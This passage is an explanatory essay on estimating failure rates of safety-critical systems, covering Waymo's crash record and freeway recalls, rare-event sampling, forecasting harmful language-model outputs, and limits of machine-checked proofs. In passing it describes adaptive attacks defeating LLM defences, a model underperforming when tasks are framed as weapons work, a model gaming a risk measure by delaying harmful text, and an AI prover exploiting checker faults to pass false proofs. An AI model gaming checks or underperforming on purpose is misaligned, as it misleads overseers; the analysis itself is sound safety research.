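Waymo may not need billions of miles to settle this, because Kalra and Paddock's largest figures are for a car only slightly safer than a human driver. If three fatal crashes are counted so far, Waymo would have to reach about 434 million miles without another to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below The Argument's figure. That would take roughly ten more months at its average pace between September 2025 and June 2026, about 16 million miles a month. The result would still compare driving mostly on city streets with driving on all American roads, and it would come years after the public began sharing the streets with the cars.

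### Larger fleets and who bears the risk

Derek Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 625 million miles a year and reach 8.8 billion in 14 years.

Jones was replying to an earlier message in which Strigini defended the RAND conclusion. Strigini argued that if accident-free driving is the only evidence, people must wait a long time before they can claim acceptable safety. Jones is right that the wait in years depends on the size of the fleet, but a larger fleet does not reduce the number of miles needed, and the public is exposed to the cars for all of them.

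Over 8.8 billion miles, a fleet with the human death rate would kill about 96 people, and a fleet with twice that rate would kill about 192. Human drivers would have killed about 96 people over the same distance, so the experiment would cause no additional deaths in the first case and about 96 in the second. Nobody knows the number of additional deaths when the experiment begins. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would kill about one person in its first 10 million miles. Jones's fleet would cover that distance in four working days, perhaps before anyone had investigated the first crash.

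This is a reason to start with a small fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as people learn more. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggested that society could accept a less demanding target early in a system's life. They wanted people to treat this openly as a political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to claim more than the evidence supports.

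### Injuries as a substitute for deaths

In Kalra and Paddock's table, injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers need about one-seventieth of the miles to measure the injury rate. They could then try to estimate the death rate from it. If deaths were a fixed share of injuries, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply an 82% reduction in fatal ones.

Waymo's figures give reason to doubt that the share of injury crashes that are serious is fixed. About 1 in 18 injury crashes is serious in its human benchmark, compared with about 1 in 60 for its own cars. A likely explanation is that the cars avoid intersection crashes much better than front-to-rear ones, which changes the mix of crashes. Using the human ratio to predict the cars' serious crashes from their injury crashes would have given about ten, but there were about three.

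For deaths, the error may go the other way. Combining Waymo's benchmark with The Argument's estimate suggests that about 1 in 12 serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal, while at least two of Waymo's three serious crashes apparently were. Three crashes are too few to establish Waymo's ratio, and the two human figures cover different roads. But people who apply Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths are assuming that its serious crashes are fatal as often as those of human drivers, and the few available cases do not support that. Injury rates are still useful because injuries matter in themselves.

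### Searching for rare failures and reweighting them

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and testers can choose which situations to simulate. Suppose that on 1 trip in 10,000 another vehicle cuts in dangerously close to a self-driving car, that the car crashes in 1 in 100 of these cases, and that it never crashes otherwise. It then crashes once in a million trips, so testers who simulated ordinary traffic would need a million trips to see one crash on average. With importance sampling, they simulate dangerous situations more often than these occur and then correct for having done so:

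1. They simulate 10,000 trips, half drawn from ordinary traffic and half with a dangerous cut-in.
2. About 50 of the trips end in a crash.
3. They give each crash a weight, which is the frequency of its situation in real traffic divided by its frequency in the tests. For a cut-in, this is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of trips: 50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 1 in a million.

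Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million trips to produce as many crashes.

The result can be badly wrong if the testers overlook a danger. Suppose the car also crashes whenever it meets an unusual layout of roadworks, which happens on 1 trip in 50,000. The true rate is then 21 in a million. There is a 90% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary trips includes these roadworks, in which case the testers will still report about 1 in a million. If one trip does include them, that crash has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million. The method is right on average, but any single estimate is likely to be far off. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage".

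In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, proposes that testers train a statistical model to find where failures are likely, concentrate their tests there, and keep some tests for ordinary conditions. A formula then converts the weighted failures into an upper bound on the true failure rate. The bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the testers know how often each situation occurs in use.

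*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) compares importance sampling with ordinary sampling as ways to put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one experiment, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights and failed about 1.37% of the time. With a million simulations, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, while ordinary sampling gave 1.43%. In another experiment, a simulated car had to brake behind the vehicle ahead and failed about 0.85% of the time. The bound approached that rate much faster with importance sampling than with ordinary sampling.

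The formula is less useful when failures are very rare, which they were not in these experiments. At 95% confidence, the bound after N simulations is at least about 8.6/N, even if no simulation fails. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take at least 8.6 billion simulations, compared with 3 billion under the 3/n rule. Importance sampling can produce a good estimate of a very low rate from far fewer runs, but only if the testers sample the conditions in which failures occur. To justify a very low upper limit, they also need grounds for believing that failures do not occur elsewhere. A proof of the kind that Ray and Thakkar's solver provides could supply those grounds.

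### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem, since they may test a model on thousands of prompts while users send billions. Importance sampling can help too, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that when testers apply it to a model's inputs, they often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs. They then estimate the probability of those outputs as zero, although it is actually higher.

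*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to extrapolate from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, measure this probability for each test prompt and examine how it grows among the most dangerous ones.

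Suppose that the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts each get a harmful answer with a probability of at least 0.0001, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 0.001. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so the second is 0.75 times the first. Jones and colleagues found that this factor often stays roughly constant each time the prompts become ten times rarer. Multiplying 6.91 by 0.75 gives 5.18, or a probability of about 0.006 for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 prompts. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives a probability of about 0.02 for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000.

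Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across different sample sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were too low 34% of the time. Another language model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instruction, so the prompts in the small sample closely resembled those in the large one. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts, or check a forecast against billions of real prompts.

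The method did worse on more varied prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They explain that a small sample may miss a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt, and the common prompts may reveal little about it.

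Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures follow the forecast more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error to about a third. But a model trained to score well on a measure of risk may improve its score without becoming safer, for example by producing the harmful text later in its response. They therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements that were not used in training.

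Small samples can also mislead researchers about how quickly extreme results become rarer. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured this for the toxicity of a model's responses, with and without a disturbance to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the disturbance seemed to have a large effect, and a standard check found nothing wrong with the fitted curves. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about one-thirtieth as large. Zhou did not test Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but those forecasts also depend on a few extreme results, since they use only the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample.

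OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use more closely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes having a new model write the next response in past conversations with users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested four models on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they recorded their predictions before looking at data from its release. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts.

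Replaying conversations gives good evidence about misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method becomes less informative as events become rarer. If OpenAI replayed all 1.3 million conversations with one model and saw no cases of a dangerous behaviour, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be about 2,300 cases per billion conversations.

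## Whether a measured failure rate holds when conditions change

OpenAI's replayed conversations can predict a new model's failures only if future users ask for much the same things as past ones. Every measured failure rate has this limit, because it describes a system together with its operational profile. Suppose the situations a system meets fall into types, which make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of its use, and the system fails in them with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on. Then

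failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

A delivery robot might fail on 1 in 100,000 ordinary trips and on 1 in 100 trips past roadworks. If 1 trip in 1,000 passes roadworks, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. If the city then digs up more streets and 1 trip in 10 passes roadworks, the overall rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, roughly fifty times as high, even though the robot hasn't changed.

A new environment changes how often each situation arises, and a software update changes how likely the system is to fail in each one. An attacker can steer the system into the one situation where it fails. Testers may also treat two requests as the same task when the system handles them differently.

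### Waymo's cars on freeways

An average over several cities can hide large differences between them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall reduction in Waymo's reportable crashes at 68%, but the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, there were 4% more crashes. If Waymo expanded mainly into places like San Francisco, its overall advantage would shrink even if its cars drove as well as before.

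Driving on freeways was a bigger change in conditions. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. According to the federal recall report, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), this happened because the cars failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

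Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA letter, 2026). It began installing a fix on 16 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

The correction did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes.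 Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had solved one problem before filing and was still working on the other.

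### Why the regulator acted despite a good record

Waymo called the construction-zone incidents "largely isolated", and it could point out that they caused no injuries or collisions. It could also cite its overall record, which by its own count is 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so eleven closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November come to about one in 260,000 rides.

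That figure is reassuring mainly because most rides never come near a closed freeway lane. If 1 ride in 1,000 encountered one, the cars would have driven into about 1 in 260 of those closures. The real proportion depends on how many closures Waymo's cars passed safely, which a count of incidents does not include.

The crash record could not have revealed the problem either. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and its latest data end in June. Crash counts also leave out any drive through a work zone that ends without a crash, whether by a person or a Waymo car, so they cannot show which enters closed lanes more often.

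Cars with identical software also tend to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes. An average failure rate per mile therefore understates the danger to a road crew whose cones confuse the software.

The DMV said it imposed the restriction because the problem had recurred. Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company took corrective action for the incidents in May, so the regulator could conclude that the fault remained without knowing a precise failure rate. It could also remove this hazard without stopping Waymo's service on city streets. The restriction might still do harm if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often on freeways than Waymo's cars, but Waymo's surface-street comparison cannot show whether human drivers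 do crash more often there.

Other recalls also involved conditions that make up little of a car's driving. In May 2026, NHTSA recorded a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus recall of December 2025 concerned cars that stopped for a bus but set off again before it had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. Cars can do badly in such conditions and still have an excellent average over 271 million miles.

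### What evidence survives an update

Like Koopman, Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that changes to Waymo's software make its past miles hard to interpret. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless an assessor extends the method to allow for the change. But engineers can still use some of their earlier evidence after an update if they can defend an assumption about what has changed.

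The simplest assumption is that the new version is no worse than the old one. An assessor who relies on this assumption must add her doubt about it to her doubt about the old version's failure rate, as with the two shutdown channels.

Engineers can often do better by running recorded inputs through both versions. New failures can occur only where the two versions act differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of uses on which the versions differ

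Suppose the old version ran 100,000 times without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, and the new version behaves differently on 1 use in 1,000. The new version's failure rate could then be as high as about 1 in 1,000. But if engineers test 3,000 of the cases that differ and see no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate among those cases is 1 in 1,000. Those cases then add at most 1 in a million to the total failure rate, and its upper bound falls to about 3.1 in 100,000. Because the calculation combines two 95% bounds, the assessor can be only 90% confident in the result.

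Testing a new version on recorded inputs works well for a program that handles separate requests, but less well for a car. If the new version brakes slightly earlier, the car will be in a different position a second later, and the recording will no longer match what its sensors would detect. Retraining a learned model can also change nearly all its outputs a little, and engineers then have to decide which differences matter.

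### An opponent who chooses the input

If one input in a billion triggers a fault, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ under random use, but an attacker who knows that input can make the system fail every time. Even if the testers measured the 10⁻⁹ rate perfectly, it applies to users who are not trying to make the system fail.

Suppose a system fails on one particular string of 30 binary digits, out of about a billion possible strings. An attacker who guessed at random would need about a billion attempts to find it. But if the system's response time reveals how many digits at the start of a guess are correct, she can correct the first wrong digit and try again, and she will find the string within about 30 attempts. She can then publish it for people with no skill to use.

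Attackers can succeed by repeating an attack that usually fails. If an attack succeeds on 1 attempt in 1,000 and attempts are unlimited, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also change their methods. Language model defences with very low measured failure rates have failed against testers who adapted their attacks to them. A rate measured against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence about attackers who will try something else, so developers have a reason to limit by design what a successful attacker can achieve.

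### The same task in different words

Failure rates can also change when nobody is attacking and the task seems the same. Suppose two language models each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. The first always gets the same 3% wrong. The second can answer every question but has an independent 3% chance of a mistake on each try. If testers ask each question in ten different wordings, the first model still answers 97% of the questions correctly in all ten, while the second does so for only about 74% (0.97¹⁰).

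The two models have the same single-try score, so someone who asks one question once faces a 3% chance of a wrong answer from either. The test with ten wordings matters more to a company that needs the right answer every time, however its customers word the question.

A model's failure rate could depend on a task's stated purpose as well as its wording. For example, a model might complete 60% of a set of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as work on a video game, but only 40% when they describe the same tasks as work on a weapons simulator.

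Testers who used only the first description would overestimate the model's output under the second by half. They would probably not think to record the stated purpose in the operational profile, because the coding work is the same.

### Logs that omit the kind of failure

An assessor can allow for differences like these only if the records contain them. Salako and Muhammad study a gap in the records of a self-driving car's runtime monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a coarse log records only that it failed.

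The conservative Bayesian method looks for the worst answer consistent with an assessor's beliefs, so it might seem to protect her from this gap. In one example, she starts 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most about 1 in 9 billion decisions. She then sees enough decisions without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below a chosen limit. Up to this point, the log's level of detail makes no difference. Then the monitor fails once, and she calculates how many more decisions without a failure she needs to regain her 95% confidence.

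If there were about 900 billion clean decisions before the failure, the answers are as follows.

| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Only that a failure occurred | About 10 billion |
| Which kind of failure it was, and that neither kind can be rarer than a stated minimum | About 10 trillion |
| Which kind of failure it was, but only a minimum for the two kinds together | No number is enough |

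The reason lies in how strongly each possible monitor predicts the log. Let P be the probability of a false alarm on any one decision, and Q the probability of a missed danger. The probability of one false alarm at a given point among n decisions, with all the others correct, is

P × (1 − P − Q)ⁿ⁻¹

If the log does not show which kind of failure occurred, P + Q replaces the first P. An assessor who has assumed only that P + Q is above some tiny minimum cannot exclude the possibility that every monitor that meets the target makes only one kind of mistake. If those monitors never raise false alarms, P is zero for all of them, and a single false alarm proves that the monitor being assessed does not meet the target. The calculation with P + Q leaves out this possibility because P + Q is never zero.

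An assessor may reasonably find it absurd that one false alarm could permanently destroy her confidence. She can avoid that result if she has evidence, perhaps from similar monitors, that even good monitors make both kinds of mistake. But even then, she needs about a thousand times as many clean decisions as she would have estimated from the coarse log. The numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad assume that someone can reliably judge whether each intervention was necessary.

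If the log does not distinguish the two kinds of failure, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. For two failures, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

They also consider an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. Failure-free decisions at first raise her worst-case confidence in the car's reliability but eventually lower it towards zero, because a very long failure-free run may show only that the car has stayed in easy conditions. It could still fail often in others.

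### Monitoring, restrictions and gradual release

Developers can respond to changing conditions by continuing to count failures after release. How soon they notice a change depends on how common the failures are. At about 16 million miles a month, Waymo's cars have a serious crash roughly once every six months. Even if the rate rose tenfold, there would be fewer than two a month, and it could take a couple of months to be sure of the change. Injury crashes are more useful because there are about eleven a month, so a doubling would probably be noticeable within a month or two. Incidents without a crash can give an even earlier warning, as the closed-lane incidents did in California.

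Monitoring also needs consistent records. IIHS says its researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the federal crash data, and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Until a rule change in 2025, companies also had to report minor incidents such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. A fall in reported crashes could therefore come from the new rule rather than better driving. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the current system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

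Restricting where a system may operate can prevent some changes in the conditions it operates under. California's updated regulations let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone for driverless cars, according to Sierra Daily News. Cars already inside must leave, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

A restriction works best when the operator can enforce it without relying on the ability that failed. Waymo can use a map to keep its cars off freeways, but not to keep them out of every closed lane, because workers may put out cones overnight and a car that fails to recognise the cones will not detect the closure. A ban on all freeways is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on closed lanes, although it excludes many stretches of road where the cars drive well. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond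 to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Developers can also release a system in stages, so that few people are exposed while the evidence is weak. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at each stage supports a conservative prediction about the next. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free operation, an assessor who knows nothing else about the system can be 90% sure that the next stage will be free of failures only if that stage is at most one-ninth as long as all the previous driving. After 9 million miles without a failure, the developer could drive another 1 million. If each stage were one-ninth of the total so far, doubling the mileage would take about seven stages. Design evidence that the system may be fault-free would justify longer stages.

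The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the earlier ones. Miles driven on city streets cannot justify the same confidence on freeways, so a developer that adds freeways should start again there with a small fleet. Gradual release is also weak protection against attack, because someone who finds a way to make the system fail can wait to use it until millions of people depend on the system.

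## What a design guarantee leaves uncovered

A proof that covers every possible input holds whichever inputs users or attackers choose, so it avoids the main weakness of a measured failure rate. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, not the system itself.

An assessor could in principle give each proof a probability of being wrong and include it in her calculations. But if she learned that a proof was wrong, she would still not know how often the system fails, which might be constantly or almost never. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make mistakes in proofs much less common, but they expected the mismatch between description and reality to remain. Bridge builders allow for such a mismatch by making a bridge stronger than their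 calculations require. Software engineers mostly can't do this, because they have no clear measure of the stress on a program.

A failure can escape a design guarantee in four ways:

- The specification is wrong. The A320's software at Warsaw did what its specification required, and the aircraft overran the runway.
- An assumption about the environment is false. Mobileye's following distance is too short if the car ahead brakes harder than the formula allows.
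- Some part of the trusted base is faulty. A compiler, for example, may turn a correct program into incorrect machine instructions.
- The guarantee never named the harm. A limiter on a morphine pump doesn't help a patient whose pump delivers nothing.

### Testing software that engineers have proved correct

Compilers allow a fair test of how much a proof adds to reliability, because many of them do the same job and one, CompCert, had a proof covering much of its code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults to compiler developers.

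CompCert had far fewer faults than the other compilers. Yang and colleagues found none in the stages that its developers had proved correct, although the same stages in other compilers had plenty. The faults they found in CompCert lay outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the C program. Another came from CompCert's description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor does not have.

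Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The others were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves.

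Both studies found that proofs work where engineers apply them. But the word "verified" can mislead customers, because a fault in the layer next to the verified part can cause the same crash as a fault inside it. Rushby, drawing on experience, had ranked mistakes in the specification as the greatest danger, followed by gaps between the proof and the running program. Fonseca and colleagues found more gaps than specification mistakes, but they studied only three research systems, too few to settle the order.

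A test from April 2026 gave much the same result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. They had proved that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how the tester deleted the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent hunting for faults would not give up on code it knew to be verified. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to try to crash it.

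In 105.8 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code. They found two faults outside it:

- The part that opens archives, about which nobody had proved anything, reads a file's size from the archive and requests that much memory. An archive of 156 bytes that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program crash.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, sets aside 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. Its numbers go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again from zero, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and may read far more data into them.

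The 105.8 million clean fuzzing runs are good evidence that the proof is not badly wrong, but they do not measure how often users would see a failure. The 3/n rule does not apply to these runs, because a fuzzer picks inputs that are likely to cause trouble and builds many of them from earlier ones. We therefore cannot use the rule to conclude that the verified code fails less than about once in 35 million runs.

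### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

For decades, proofs of this kind were impractical for most developers, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this has changed. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

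The libraries were all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so they already had small test programs that pass arbitrary data to the library and watch for errors. Anthropic turned 239 of these tests into theorems:

1. It started from the compiled form of each test program, for a type of processor called RISC-V.
2. It wrote down what the test was supposed to show, but for every input smaller than 64 MB: the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code).
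3. Claude wrote a proof of that statement.
4. The kernel of Rocq, the component of a proof system that does the actual checking, checked the proof.

A 64 MB file contains more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits. Fuzzing can only ever test a negligible share of them.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. During the proof work, Claude found and corrected hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed. One fault caused the library libexpat to write past the end of reserved memory when given certain inputs. Attempting a proof can expose such a fault because the proof cannot be completed while any input still causes a crash.

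Where Claude corrected a fault, the theorem applies to the corrected program, and people who run an older copy still have the fault. Claude found no proof for some other test programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those. The 239 are therefore only the successes, and that number alone does not show how often an attempt succeeds.

The theorems cover only the calls the tests make, and an application may use other functions in the same library or use the same ones in a different order. Each theorem also assumes that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a processor and a version of Linux that behave as Anthropic's model describes. OpenNET lists threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), code loaded while the program runs, and misbehaving hardware among the dangers the theorems leave out. Threads are a serious danger.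 The Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler came from two parts of a program working at the same time on shared data.

A program that never crashes may still do the wrong thing. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the theorem, unless an assertion in the test checked the output. The library would be useless, but an attacker could not use it to corrupt the computer's memory, which is the danger Anthropic set out to exclude.

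### What remains in the trusted base

Anthropic proved its theorems about compiled programs, so the trusted base does not include the compiler, a large component that Yang and colleagues found to be faulty. But this also means that each theorem applies to only one kind of processor. The same library compiled for a laptop contains different instructions, so a theorem about the RISC-V version does not apply to the laptop version.

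Other groups have begun to cover the processors that most people use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the usual processor type in desktop computers and servers. x86 instructions are harder to describe than those of RISC-V, so the description is more likely to contain mistakes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the Signal messaging app's code for AArch64, the processor type in most phones. One of these properties is that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.

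The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so a reviewer can concentrate on those 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the total. That is still more than twice the length of the operating system core seL4.

The reviewer also has to trust things that she may never have thought about. For one proof about RISC-V, the Ethereum Foundation lists what must be trusted: the official description of the processor's instructions, the software that translates this description and the program's own rules into Lean, and the wording of the theorems and any axioms they use. If the translation software drops a condition, Lean will correctly accept a proof about the wrong thing.

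The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of the theorem that fits in a screenshot, whereas the genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since corrected it.

Faults in proof checkers worried engineers less when people wrote the proofs. A mathematician who believes a theorem is unlikely to stumble on an obscure fault that makes the checker accept a false proof. An AI system that tries millions of variations until the checker accepts one might find such a fault, even if nobody intended it to. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider this possibility, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard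 way to validate them.

### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

Keles argues that making proofs easier to produce also weakens an informal safeguard. When CompCert and seL4 appeared, a proof took so much work that readers assumed its authors had chosen a property worth proving. Other researchers then spent years reviewing the definitions and building on them, and still found bugs. AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, by Keles's rough guess, and that kind of review cannot keep up. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved.

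The lean-zip theorem shows why the wording of a guarantee matters. On its own, the statement that decompression reverses compression would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. This is a more demanding claim, because a program that did nothing would not meet that specification.

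Often no precise description of what a system should do exists. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that the Python language has no precise written definition. The reference manual covers normal use, but in practice CPython, the standard program for running Python, defines the language. By that definition CPython can never be wrong, yet some of its behaviour is plainly a mistake.

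Andrews and Zhang had an AI model copy CPython's functions into Lean, one line at a time, and test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November 2026 a second agent had checked and accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern ordinary Python code that can crash the program or corrupt its memory.

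A proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong. Anthropic faced this problem when Claude wrote a program that runs a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal specification of the language. To check the specification, Anthropic compared the program with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases. This low rate of disagreement supports the specification, though randomly generated programs may differ from the ones people write.

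Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications, describing the system and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with these tasks, but the Signal project supports their conclusion. Its agents found the proofs by themselves, while people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus also say that attempting a proof is useful even if nobody finishes it, because stating a program's behaviour exactly is a good way to find bugs.

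Some properties are harder to specify than others. "No input makes the program crash" means nearly the same for a compression library as for an XML reader, so Anthropic could reuse one pattern for 239 tests. Developers can't reuse a pattern to specify what a hospital's booking system should do when two patients want the same bed. Keles compares software to a car, whose engine has a clear task and whose seat has to suit its users. Proofs will probably spread fastest among software components with clear tasks.

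### Assumptions about the physical world

Machines that move have to rely on many more assumptions than a compression library does. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a car or a drone. They separate an abstract guarantee, which is about a model, from an operational one, which is about the real system in its real surroundings:

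the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions hold ⇒ the real system satisfies the guarantee

If an assumption is false, the theorem about the model is still true, but engineers can no longer apply it to the machine.

In 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, Li and colleagues found 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, or about four assumptions per paper. Suppose a guarantee depends on four assumptions and an engineer is 95% sure of each. In the worst case, the four 5% doubts add up, and she can be only 80% sure that all four assumptions hold, even if the proof is flawless.

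Assumptions about the model were the most common. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only if the system started in a suitable state, just as the Simplex architecture protects an aircraft only if the aircraft starts inside the recovery region. Papers often described sensing and perception too vaguely to test and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks, so the real number of conditions is probably higher than 423. Li and colleagues ask researchers to state starting conditions openly and to test their assumptions about sensors.

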